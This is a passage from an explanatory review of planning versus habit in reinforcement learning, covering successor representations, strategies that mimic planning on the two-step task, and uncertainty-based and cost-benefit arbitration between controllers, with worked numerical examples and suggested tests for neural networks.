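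Suppose instead that the food stays put and someone swaps the doors, so that the left room now leads to the cellar. The agent again learns this by starting in the side rooms. It updates its predictions for those rooms but not for the two moves at the entrance, so it still expects left to end in the kitchen. It goes left and finds the cellar's 2 units of food. A planner would go right, because it would combine its knowledge that the entrance leads to the right room with its knowledge that the right room now leads to the kitchen.

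| What changed | Cached values: left, right | Successor representation: left, right | Planner: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 2 | 10, 2 | 10, 2 |
| The food | 10, 2 | 2, 10 | 2, 10 |
| The doors | 10, 2 | 10, 2 | 2, 10 |

The agent would also undervalue new food in a place it had seldom visited. If the left room had a door to an empty attic, the agent would rarely have gone there, so its stored number of visits to the attic would be close to zero. Putting 50 units of food in the attic would barely change the value of going left, because the agent would multiply 50 by that number. Researchers call this kind of problem policy revaluation, because the agent has to change its later choices to benefit from the food.

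The two-step task changes rewards but not transitions, so it cannot reveal these failures. With stored predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two screens, a successor representation gives the same values, 0.575 and 0.675, as the planner in the earlier example. It also passes the devaluation test, because that test too changes only rewards.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) therefore tested people on both kinds of change. In their procedure, which *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* also describes, participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped, and say which starting picture they now prefer. People adjusted better to swapped rewards than to swapped transitions. Cached values should fail both tests and ordinary planning should pass both, so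 neither predicts this difference. People did adjust somewhat to the swapped transitions, and took longer to respond, so the researchers proposed that people combine a successor representation with some planning.

A larger experiment complicates that account. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026), 130 light drinkers searched a virtual apartment with ten states for hidden cash. They adapted well when a reward changed, but when the transitions between states changed, they altered their route no more often than in a control condition that gave them no reason to. Both results fit a successor representation. However, they adapted equally well when a large reward appeared in a place they had rarely visited, which an ordinary successor representation does not allow.

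Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People might be planners who learn quickly about rewards and slowly about transitions. Or they might store predictions based on random wandering instead of their own usual routes, which would give the rarely visited place some weight. The second explanation fitted the choices slightly better, especially in a version that predicts visits to only a few important places. Response times also supported it. People answered faster after a transition change (529 milliseconds) than after a reward change (576 milliseconds), and someone recalculating a route should not speed up. But Momennejad and colleagues found the opposite pattern, and Musial and colleagues say they cannot rule out the planner.

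They also tested people in a virtual bar, where both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely more on model-free control and less on stored predictions. If that is right, a change of setting can make behaviour less flexible even when people were doing little planning to begin with. A detector that treated every loss of flexibility as the end of planning would misclassify this change.

### Looking up an action for each goal

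A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as an extra input and returns an action. For the building, it could be a two-entry table that maps the kitchen to "go left" and the cellar to "go right". When the food moves to the cellar, the agent only has to change its goal and look up the other entry. Something still has to choose the goal, but comparing two known amounts of food is much easier than working out a route.

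Such an agent passes the devaluation test if it knows which outcome has lost its value and has learned how to reach another. It can also produce the planning pattern in the two-step task. After a win on the blue screen, it makes blue its goal and looks up its entry for blue, which is B. It fails when the doors change, because its entries are then wrong. It has no entry for a goal it never practised, although a neural network might guess well if the new goal resembles familiar ones. Success with a new goal is therefore weaker evidence of planning than success with a new layout.

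### Simple rules that produce the planning pattern

An agent can appear to plan without having explicit goals. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated a range of strategies and found several that the usual analysis can mistake for planning. Planning gave no advantage on the original task. With settings chosen to maximise reward, a planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%. Kool and colleagues found the same across a wide range of settings. Because an animal would have little reason to plan on that task, Akam and colleagues simulated a simpler one with clearer differences. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each second-stage state had a single option. The better state gave a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. On this task, the planner was rewarded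 on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

These changes also made the model-free learner look like a planner. An agent that already prefers the better symbol tends to repeat that choice. It also often sees a reward after a common transition or no reward after a rare one, because the common transition takes it to the better state. These outcomes therefore correlate with repetition in the analysis, even though the agent ignores transitions. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the false signal.

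That correction does not help with an agent that uses the place of the last reward as a cue. Call the second states a and b, where A usually leads to a and B to b. The agent needs four rules:

- After a reward in a, choose A.
- After a reward in b, choose B.
- After no reward in a, choose B.
- After no reward in b, choose A.

Model-free learning can acquire all four, since each is a response to a situation. They remain correct when the better state changes, so they never need updating once learned. This is close to a habit by the definitions used so far, yet it produces the full planning pattern. The agent can be distinguished from a planner because its choice depends only on the last trial, while a planner's choice reflects rewards from many earlier trials, with older ones counting for less.

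A better imitator tracks the probability that state a is currently the good one. It updates this probability after each trial, and usually chooses A if it is above one half and B if it is below. Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state strategy, because the agent infers something it cannot see. It earned about as much as the planner, and the influence of earlier trials on its choices faded in the same gradual way. Comparing how well the two models fitted the choices did distinguish them, but the simulated sessions had 10,000 trials, far more than most experiments.

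Akam and colleagues doubt that this explains the standard human results, because people do only about 200 trials and know the task's structure in advance. The rules become worth learning only after the better state has changed many times. They are a more likely explanation for heavily trained animals and trained neural networks, and perhaps for people with long practice, who still show the planning pattern while doing a demanding second task.

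One remedy is to change the transitions as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. A reward in state a then no longer always points to A, so the four rules fail. An agent could still choose correctly without looking ahead if it tracked both the better state and the current transitions, since there are only four combinations, each with one correct answer. A network might learn to do this with enough training on such reversals.

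### Neural networks on the two-step task

This is why it is hard to interpret the recurrent network in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), which behaved in a model-based way after model-free training. The researchers trained it on many short episodes of a modified two-step task. One second state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better state varied at random between episodes. The common transitions happened 75% of the time and were the same in every episode. The network received its last action and last reward as inputs. After training, the researchers froze its weights and tested it on new episodes, where its choices showed an almost perfect planning pattern.

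Because its weights were frozen, the network could only have learned which state was better through changes in its activity. It had therefore acquired a second, faster way of learning, different from the model-free method that trained it. Removing the reward input reduced its performance to chance, which confirms that it was learning from rewards within each episode. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018) proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way, and its simulated network also showed the planning pattern.

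Neither result shows that the network searched. Because the transitions never changed, a reward in one state always favoured the same first action. A single reward also raised the probability that this state was the better one from 50% to 90%, so the network would have done well with just the four rules. Wang and colleagues suspect a model-free mechanism of this sort, citing Akam and colleagues. They expect more explicitly model-based computation in networks trained on more varied problems, such as random mazes, which have too many layouts for a network to learn a separate response to each.

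Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, propose that these agents keep a running belief about which task they are in. They compared an ordinary recurrent network with a second network, whose memory they wiped after each round and which they then gave the identity of the task. On a two-armed gambling task and a corridor with food at one end or the other, the two networks learned at similar rates and ended up behaving alike, so the ordinary network's memory probably stored little more than the task's identity. Alver and Precup argue that keeping such a belief also explains the planning pattern, since working out the right belief requires a model of the task. But they did not test the two-step task, and a network can use such a model to interpret what has happened without using it to predict the result of each action.

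*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) presented the same task to GPT-3 as text and found signs of model-based learning. GPT-3 is now of historical interest, and its result is open to the same objections as the recurrent network's. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) gave a set of psychology tasks to 35 language models and found that asking a model to step back and consider the general problem first made its choices more model-based, so the pattern depends partly on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan and colleagues, 2024) examined the internal activity of Llama 3 70B as it solved simple reward-learning problems. The study found signals that match the prediction errors of model-free learning, and editing those signals disrupted the model's estimates of value. A language model can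 therefore contain model-free mechanisms without having been trained by trial and error on the task.

### Which tests separate planning from its imitators

The most useful single test is to change a transition, let the agent learn of the change away from its starting point, and then return it to the start. A network with frozen weights can plan and still fail, if it looks ahead using a model that it cannot revise. An agent like Dyna, which trains offline on simulated experience, may pass without looking ahead if it has time to train on the change before the test. It is therefore best to test a network soon after the change, and to use a kind of change that it can detect but has not learned a routine response to in training. Even then, a pass shows only that the agent combined separate pieces of knowledge to predict an outcome, not that it compared several plans, as search requires.

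| Strategy | Familiar reward changes | Two-step task | Transition changes away from the start | What separates it from planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Adapts | Planning pattern | Adapts, if its model can update | |
| Cached values | Does not adapt | Model-free pattern, with false signs of planning in some versions | Does not adapt | Devaluation, or the two-step task with the correction for correct choices |
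| Successor representation | Adapts | Planning pattern | Does not adapt | A reward change combined with a transition change |
| Goal-conditioned lookup | Adapts, if it has practised the new goal | Planning pattern | Does not adapt | A reward change combined with a transition change |
| Last reward as a cue | Adapts only through its usual cues | Planning pattern | Does not adapt | The influence of earlier trials, or transition reversals |
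| Latent-state strategy | Adapts only through its usual cues | Planning pattern | Adapts only to changes it met in training | A new kind of transition change, or model fitting on very long records |
| Fixed action sequences | May not adapt | Looks like a mixture | May not adapt | Second choices after a rare transition, with response times |

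## Choosing between planning and habit by uncertainty

An agent that can both plan and act from habit needs a way to choose which controls its next action. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain tracks the uncertainty in each controller's estimate of an action's value and relies on the controller with the more certain estimate. Their model treats habit as model-free control with cached values, so the doubts about equating the two also apply to their model.

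### Two estimates of the same value

The model represents the lever-pressing task as a small tree of states. At the start, pressing the lever drops a pellet into a food tray, while going to the tray earns nothing. Once the pellet has dropped, going to the tray gets the food, while pressing again ends the trial without a reward. Both controllers estimate $Q(s,a)$, which here is the probability that the rat will eventually get a reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

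The planner learns the tree from experience, estimating where each action leads and how likely each final state is to bring a reward that the rat values. It then searches the tree by repeating the one-step look-ahead, assuming the best action at each later state, until it reaches a final state, whose value is the probability of reward there. Several trees could fit the planner's limited experience, so the search produces a range of possible values for each action.

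The habit controller stores a range of possible values for each action in each state, but not what the action leads to. After each action, it adjusts that range to agree better with the one stored for the next state. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the controller corrects one estimate using another that may also be wrong.

Each controller therefore has a best estimate (the mean of its range) and an uncertainty (the variance). For each action, the model uses the mean from the controller with the smaller variance:

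$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \bar{Q}_{\text{plan}}(s,a) & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{plan}} < \mathrm{Var}_{\text{habit}} \\ \bar{Q}_{\text{habit}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rat then usually takes the action with the highest value. The choice between controllers depends on how certain each one is, not on which gives the higher value. If the planner is more certain and the food has lost its worth, the rat uses the planner's low value for pressing and presses less.

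The variance measures a controller's uncertainty about the odds, not the randomness of individual outcomes. If a lever delivers a reward half the time and the controller has established that the probability is exactly one half, the variance is zero, even though the controller cannot predict the result of any single press.

### Why the planner leads early and can lose later

Suppose a rat presses a lever and collects a pellet for the first time. The planner can now link the lever to the pellet and the pellet to the tray, so it can find the route to food by searching from the start. Plain Q-learning with a learning rate of one half raises the value of going to the tray from 0 to 0.5, but the lever's value stays at 0 because the next state had no value when the rat pressed. The lever's value reaches 0.25 on the second trial and 0.5 on the third. Cached values need more experience because rewards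 affect the values of earlier actions only gradually. In all the simulations by Daw and colleagues, the planner was more certain than the habit controller early in training, although both began equally uncertain.

More training does not completely remove this advantage. Both controllers give older trials less and less weight because the task may change. Each estimate therefore depends on a limited amount of recent experience, and its uncertainty levels off above zero. The habit controller uses that experience less efficiently, so its estimates would always remain more uncertain than the planner's if nothing else mattered.

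The habit system can catch up with the planner because search introduces error. A brain can't follow every branch of a wide or deep tree, so it leaves some out. The model represents the resulting error as noise that builds up with each step of search and that training does not remove. Reading out a cached value takes almost no calculation and adds almost no noise. Daw and colleagues assumed this search noise instead of measuring it, and without it their planner would never lose control to the habit system.

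### An illustration of the crossover

The following numbers are invented and simplify the model. Suppose that after $n$ trials the habit controller's variance is $100/n$ and the planner's is $4 + 20/n$. The 4 is the fixed error from search. The two variances are equal when

$$\frac{100}{n} = 4 + \frac{20}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 20$$

The agent plans until that point because the planner's estimates are more certain, then acts from habit. If a deeper search doubles the fixed error to 8, the switch happens at $n = 10$.

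| Trials | Habit variance | Planning variance, fixed error 4 | Planning variance, fixed error 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

In this version, habit always takes over eventually. We can add forgetting by counting only the last 30 trials, so that $n$ never exceeds 30. Habit still takes over lever pressing at $n = 20$. Going to the tray is one step closer to the food and needs less search, so we give it a smaller fixed error of 2. Habit would then take over only at $n = 40$, which the agent never reaches, so the action stays goal-directed however long training lasts. Lever pressing also stays goal-directed if the rat divides its time evenly between two levers that earn different foods. Only 15 trials then count for each lever, and at $n = 15$ the planner's variance (5.3) is still below the habit controller's (6.7).

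The variances change smoothly, but control switches all at once because the rule selects only one controller. Daw and colleagues mention an alternative, averaging the controllers' values, weighted by certainty. If each controller's weight were proportional to one divided by its variance, the planner's share would fall from 71% after 5 trials to 50% after 20 and 36% after 40. Arbitration can therefore produce an abrupt switch or a gradual one, depending on how the agent combines the two values.

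### How well the model fits the animal evidence

The model reproduces the main result of the overtraining experiments, in which rats become insensitive to devaluation after long practice. It also explains why Colwill and Rescorla's rats, whose task involved more than one response, remained goal-directed. If one controller is damaged, the other controls behavior regardless of its uncertainty, which fits the opposite effects of damage to different parts of the striatum.

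There is less evidence on closeness to reward. In Killcross and Coutureau's experiment, overtrained rats kept pressing for devalued food but visited the tray less often. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that this effect was significant only when they pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain damage, and that few other experiments had measured it. The overtrained mice later showed the same pattern, as they kept pressing a lever while their checks for food still depended on the reward's value.

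Other results fit the model less easily. Because the model counts experiences, it does not explain why Adams's rats became insensitive to devaluation when the same training was spread over more days. The repeated failure to produce habits in people through longer training is less of a problem, because Tricomi's task used two snacks and the model predicts that planning lasts longer when experience is spread over several actions and outcomes. The repetition account of Miller and colleagues raises a more basic difficulty, because if a habit holds no value, it has no uncertainty about value to compare with the planner's.

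Some actions respond to devaluation only if the animal has already tasted the food in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the goal-directed system has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting the food makes the planner more certain, which lets it take control from habit. If they are right, rats with a disabled habit system should respond to devaluation without tasting the food first, because the planner would already control their actions. The usual explanation predicts that these rats would still need to taste it.

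### Reliability from recent errors

Keeping a full probability distribution for every value is a lot of work. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) replaces these distributions with a running measure of how well each system has been predicting, called its reliability. *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies* (Ding, 2025) gives the equations.

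The model-free system's reliability depends on its reward prediction errors. The agent keeps a running average $\Omega$ of their size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and compares it with the largest error so far:

$$\Omega \leftarrow \Omega + \eta\,(|RPE| - \Omega), \qquad \chi_{MF} = \frac{RPE_{max} - \Omega}{RPE_{max}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets how quickly the average changes. If the largest error has been 40 points, reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.25 when the recent average rises from 10 to 30.

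The model-based system's reliability depends on state prediction errors, which measure how surprising each new state is. If the agent's model gave the state that followed a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.1. The agent counts the errors that are close to zero ($n_0$) and those that are larger ($n_1$). With these two categories, Ding's formula simplifies to

$$\chi_{MB} = \frac{1 + n_0}{2 + n_0 + n_1}$$

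Nine small errors and one large one give a reliability of 0.83, while ten large ones give 0.08. The two reliabilities then gradually shift a weight between the systems. When all else is equal, the shift favours model-free control because planning takes more effort.

Reliability is easier to compute than variance, but it reflects both the agent's ignorance and the environment's randomness. If an agent knows perfectly that an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, its uncertainty in the sense of Daw and colleagues is zero. But every state prediction error is 0.5, so its reliability is low if 0.5 counts as a large error. An experiment that makes the environment more random can therefore reduce reliability without making the planner more ignorant.

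Lee and colleagues used this kind of randomness in their task. People in a brain scanner made two choices in a row, moving through two layers of states to reach a token. In some periods every type of token was worth money, while in others only one type was, and which one could change. These changes produced larger reward prediction errors and so made model-free control less reliable. The researchers also switched the transition odds between 90/10 and 50/50. As the theory predicts, choices were more model-based when only one type of token paid and when transitions were predictable. However, telling people which token to collect also gives them a specific goal to plan for, so they might plan more in those periods even if they aren't tracking prediction errors.

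### Looking for an arbitrator in the brain

Daw and colleagues suggested that the infralimbic cortex or the anterior cingulate cortex might act as an arbitrator. They proposed the infralimbic cortex because inactivating it makes overtrained rats goal-directed again, although researchers had not traditionally counted it as part of the habit system.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, both towards the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of the planning (model-based) and habit (model-free) systems and the result of comparing the two. When behaviour was more model-based, activity in these regions was negatively coupled with activity in areas that track model-free values. Ding notes that there was no positive coupling with areas that track model-based values. The brain may therefore arbitrate by inhibiting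 a default habit system, without having to strengthen planning.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, again found signals for both reliabilities in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. Activity there was most closely associated with the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* (2021) also reports neural correlates of this maximum reliability, from scans of 28 people. The maximum alone cannot determine which system should act, because a value of 0.8 could belong to either the planner or the habit system. Its neural signal could equally reflect general confidence. The separate reliability signals are better evidence for arbitration.

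The region may do more than choose between planning and habit. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020) examined how people weigh advice against their own experience, and found related activity in a part of the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex that overlaps the area Lee and colleagues identified.

Brain scans show correlations, so researchers have also tried to change the balance between planning and habit directly. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues tested 25 people on the two-step task on three separate days (*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, 2013). Before each test, the researchers applied magnetic pulses that dampen activity in the cortex for at least 20 minutes, targeting the right or left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, or the top of the head as a control.

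Compared with the control site, disrupting the right side reduced the model-based influence on choices (p = 0.01) without significantly changing the model-free influence (p = 0.20). Disrupting the left side had no effect on average, but people with a smaller working memory kept less model-based control afterwards. The effects of disrupting the right and left sides did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), so the experiment does not establish that the right side has a special role.

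The experiment also doesn't locate an arbitrator between planning and habit. Smittenaar and colleagues suggest that the pulses disrupted part of the planning process, making its predictions less certain and so less influential. Behaviour would also become less model-based if the pulses simply made planning worse, without any arbitration.

A later experiment is more direct because it targeted a region that earlier work had linked to the reliability of both systems. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports using weak electrical currents to excite or inhibit this region, part of the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Excitation and inhibition shifted control in opposite directions. This is the best causal evidence so far for an arbitrator in people, though it doesn't show that the region compares reliabilities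 the way the equations describe.

### Recent tests of reliability

Ding tested the theory on 452 people online and then on another 226. Participants chose between two spaceships. Each led to one of two planets, with 70/30 odds, and then to landing pads where they might find a reward. Ding varied three kinds of prediction error and measured how strongly people's next choices depended on whether the last transition had been common or rare. The theory predicts more model-based behaviour when model-free reward errors are large and when state prediction errors and the planner's reward errors are small.

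All three predictions held in the larger group. In the smaller group, both effects of reward errors held, but the effect of state prediction errors narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). When Ding fitted models with separate weights for each condition, only the effect of the planner's reward errors was significant in the smaller group. Ding suggests that state prediction errors had little influence because the transitions that produced them did not affect which spaceship was better. The same data did not consistently support rival theories in which the agent weighs the benefit of planning against the resources it requires.

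The two stronger effects have other possible explanations. Ding changed the model-free errors by changing the size of rewards, and people may plan harder when more money is at stake. Ding changed the planner's reward errors by making rewards depend on the landing pad in some sessions and on the chosen spaceship in others. When the spaceship determines the reward, a good planner should learn to ignore the planets. Its choices would then look less model-based by this measure even if it planned as much as before.

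Most of the evidence also comes from connected researchers, since O'Doherty co-wrote the original study and the one by Kim and colleagues, and supervised Ding's thesis. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) studied how monkeys arbitrate between learning which picture leads to reward and learning which movement does. It supports the general idea that animals arbitrate under uncertainty, but it did not test how they choose between habit and planning.

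### Must an agent plan to find out whether to plan?

If an agent has to search a tree to tell how uncertain the search is, it has already done the work of planning, and falling back on habit saves nothing. This is a serious objection to any theory in which habit exists to save effort. It is less serious for the original model, where both controllers produce values and habit wins by being more accurate. Daw and colleagues predict that brain areas for each controller will show its preferences even when the other is in charge. Wunderlich and colleagues found something similar when signals for both kinds of option appeared together. If both controllers always run, however, arbitration explains which one guides the action but not how the brain avoids the work of planning.

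One way to avoid this problem is to track the model's reliability, which an agent can update without searching. After each move, even a habitual one, the agent can compare the new state with the one its model predicted, which takes only a single prediction. It then has a score for its model before the next decision.

An arbitrator can also work by checking habit alone. *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (Fard and Trappenberg, 2017) describes one for a simulated robot arm that reaches for targets. Habit controls the first two movements of each attempt. After that, the arm uses habit if the latest reward prediction error is below a threshold, and otherwise takes its action from a learned model of how the arm moves. The program computes both actions at every step, but the test needs no planning, so skipping the unused calculation would not change the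 arm's choices.

Alternatively, an agent can plan in stages. Daw and colleagues point out that it can compare uncertainties at each stage of a search, then either look one step further or use a cached value for the rest. It can therefore decide that a full search isn't worthwhile without completing one. It could also learn from experience how error grows with search depth. In the crossover illustration, an agent can calculate the planner's variance from only the number of trials and the fixed error for a search of that depth.

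These shortcuts avoid circularity but are less accurate. If a model's errors are independent and it predicts a single step correctly 95% of the time, it will predict ten steps in a row correctly only about 60% of the time. A good record on single steps can therefore make a long plan look more trustworthy than it is. Running averages also lag after sudden changes, when an agent most needs to know that its habits have stopped working.

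### What to look for in a neural network

A network that switches between habit and planning need not be comparing uncertainties. It could have learned from reward when to plan, or it could respond to some feature of the situation that happens to go with unreliable habits. To say that it arbitrates by uncertainty, an experimenter would need to find several quantities in its activity:

- **Two proposed actions.** One should come from stored values or tendencies and the other from predicted consequences. Both should be readable before the network acts, at least in cases where they disagree.
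- **An estimate of error for each proposal.** It should rise when that system's predictions become less trustworthy, even if the expected reward and the difficulty of the task stay the same. To distinguish variance from reliability, the experimenter can make outcomes random but let the network learn the odds exactly. An estimate of ignorance should then fall, while an average of recent errors should stay high.
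- **A comparison that controls the action.** It should depend on both estimates and predict which proposal the network follows. A signal that carries only the higher reliability would not be enough.

An experimenter can test whether the network uses these signals by raising the estimated error of the planned proposal while leaving the proposal intact. If the network uses uncertainty to choose between planning and habit, this should move it towards the habitual action, and lowering the estimate should move it back. A probe should confirm that the planned action is still present after the edit. Without this check, the experiment would have the same weakness as the magnetic stimulation study, because an edit that damages planning also makes behaviour look more habitual.

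## Choosing between planning and habit by the cost of thinking

Under the uncertainty rule, an agent acts from habit only when planning's estimates are worse than habit's. But planning takes time that the agent could spend earning rewards, so skipping it can make sense even when a plan would be more accurate. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose that an agent plans when the expected gain from better information exceeds the average reward rate multiplied by the time planning takes.

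The idea comes from computer science. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that a program should treat each computation as an action, worth taking if it is likely to improve the program's next choice enough to outweigh the delay. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) cites their work as an early source of meta-reasoning, the study of how an agent should allocate its computation. To decide when an agent should think about an action, Keramati and colleagues used a measure of the value of information from a 1998 paper that Russell co-wrote, which had used it to decide when an agent should try an action out.

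### Deriving the rule

In this model the habit system stores a mean value and a spread for each action. Learning an action's true value helps only if it changes the choice, which can happen in two ways. The favourite may turn out to be worse than the runner-up, or another action may turn out to be better than the favourite. Call the favourite $a_1$ and the runner-up $a_2$. If planning reveals that action $a$ is really worth $x$, the gain is

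$$G_a(x) = \begin{cases} Q(a_2) - x & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } x < Q(a_2) \\ x - Q(a_1) & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } x > Q(a_1) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent doesn't know $x$ before it plans, so it averages the gain over its stored distribution for $x$. This average is the value of perfect information (VPI).

To find the cost, compare acting now with acting after a delay. Acting now on the cached value earns $Q$. Planning takes time $\tau$ and earns $Q + \text{VPI}$, but later, so the agent discounts it by $\gamma^\tau$. The agent should plan if

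$$\gamma^{\tau}\,(Q + \text{VPI}) > Q$$

In a task that repeats indefinitely, with $\gamma$ close to 1, $Q$ is roughly $\bar{R}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward per unit of time. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per second and discounts by 1% per second. Then $Q$ is about 50, and waiting one second loses 1% of it, or 0.5. With a discount of 0.1% per second, $Q$ is about 500 and the loss is again 0.5. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

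$$\text{VPI} > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

The agent can check this condition without planning. It needs only the stored means and spreads, a running average of its rewards and an estimate of how long planning takes.

The derivation assumes that planning reveals the exact value of an action. This is clearly false at the start of an unfamiliar task, when the planner's estimates may be no better than the habit system's. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their agent then wastes time thinking when it should be exploring. A second weakness is that the VPI depends only on the habit system's past experience. People often change their behaviour when told that a familiar route is closed, but this information leaves the cached values and their spreads unchanged, so the rule makes planning no more likely.

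### A worked example

Suppose two actions have cached values of 10 and 9, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 3. Planning takes one second and reveals both true values. If each second is worth 0.5 reward, planning gives up 0.5 reward.

Without planning, the agent takes the first action and expects 10. With planning, it takes whichever action is really better. The difference between the true values has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.24$, so the second action is better about 41% of the time. The expected gain is

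$$s\,\varphi(1/s) - \Phi(-1/s) \approx 4.24 \times 0.388 - 0.407 \approx 1.24$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Since 1.24 is more than 0.5, the agent plans. If practice reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the second action is better less than 1% of the time, and then only slightly. The information is worth about 0.001, and the agent acts at once. The switch comes at a standard deviation of about 1.6.

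The published rule checks each action separately. Knowing the true value of either action alone would be worth about 0.76 here, so the agent would plan even if evaluating each action took a full second.

The value of information also depends on how close the two cached values are:

| Standard deviation of each error | Worth of planning, values 10 and 9 | Worth of planning, values 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
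| 3 | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

If forgetting keeps the standard deviation from falling below 1, an agent choosing between options worth 10 and 9 ends up acting from habit, while an agent choosing between two options worth 10 each keeps planning no matter how long it trains. This matches an experiment in which rats could press one lever for food pellets or another for an equally attractive sucrose solution. Even after extensive training, devaluing one outcome immediately made them favour the other lever.

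### Response times

If habit saves time, responses should get faster when it takes over. Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever-pressing task with 40 or 240 training trials before devaluation. After 40 trials, the agent was still planning and adjusted to the devaluation at once. The agent trained for 240 trials kept pressing because it had stopped deliberating after about 100.

That agent later began to plan again. In an extinction test, the average reward falls, so the agent gives up less reward by taking time to think. The cached values of the available actions also move closer together, which makes thinking more useful. An overtrained rat should therefore press quickly at first, then hesitate and adjust later in the test. Daw and colleagues' model doesn't predict this hesitation, because its planner runs all the time, whichever controller selects the action.

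Some evidence from people supports the link between planning and response time. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned by trial and error when to touch a screen and when to hold back. They took longer to start responding while working out the rule than while applying it, and slowed down again after the rule reversed. Their movements took the same time throughout, which makes general hesitancy a less likely explanation. In other experiments, having more options slowed the responses of unpractised people but not well-practised ones. The simulated agent showed both patterns, though its response time rose linearly with the number of options, whereas people's rises logarithmically.

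Slow responses alone are weak evidence of planning. An agent acting from habit could also respond slowly when two cached values are nearly equal. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* found that people can take longer over an important decision without getting better at overriding an automatic tendency.

### Higher stakes

For the agent with cached values of 10 and 9 and a standard deviation of 1, planning is worth 0.20 but loses 0.50 in reward because of the time it takes, so the agent acts from habit. If every reward on the next trial is tripled, planning is worth 0.60 and the agent should plan. If rewards stay tripled for good, the average reward rate eventually triples too, each second spent planning loses 1.50, and the agent should return to habit. The rule therefore predicts that people will plan more when stakes are unusually high, but may not if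 stakes are always high.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, varied the stakes from trial to trial and used a cue to show whether they were high or low. In the first experiment, 98 people started each trial at one of two points, which offered different spaceships to the same two destinations. A planner could therefore use a reward earned from one starting point when choosing from the other, while a model-free learner could not. In the second experiment, 100 people did the original two-step task, on which planning earns no more than model-free control.

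| | First experiment (planning pays) | Second experiment (planning doesn't pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Median planning weight, low stakes | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Median planning weight, high stakes | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Effect of stakes on the planning weight | d = 0.32, p = 0.002 | d = 0.05, p = 0.63 |
| Effect of stakes on the consistency of choices | d = 0.40, p < 0.001 | d = 0.40, p < 0.001 |

$d$ is the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. The effect of stakes on planning was significantly larger in the first experiment than in the second (d = 0.35, p = 0.014). When more was at stake, people in the second experiment didn't reliably plan more, but their choices followed their estimated values more consistently, so they had noticed the stakes.

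*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (2022) replicated the effect, finding more model-based choices at high stakes, with a Bayes factor of nearly 7 million in favour of a difference. When the transitions kept changing, people planned less overall and the evidence for an effect of stakes was weaker, with a Bayes factor of 19.

The second experiment is hard to explain with the original VPI rule, which assumes that planning always delivers perfect information. Under that assumption, higher stakes should encourage planning even on a task where planning doesn't help. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) proposes an account that fits the result better. The brain learns how much reward each controller earns on the task, subtracts a penalty from the planner's total and favours the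 controller with more left over. If both controllers earn the same, multiplying the rewards gives planning no advantage.

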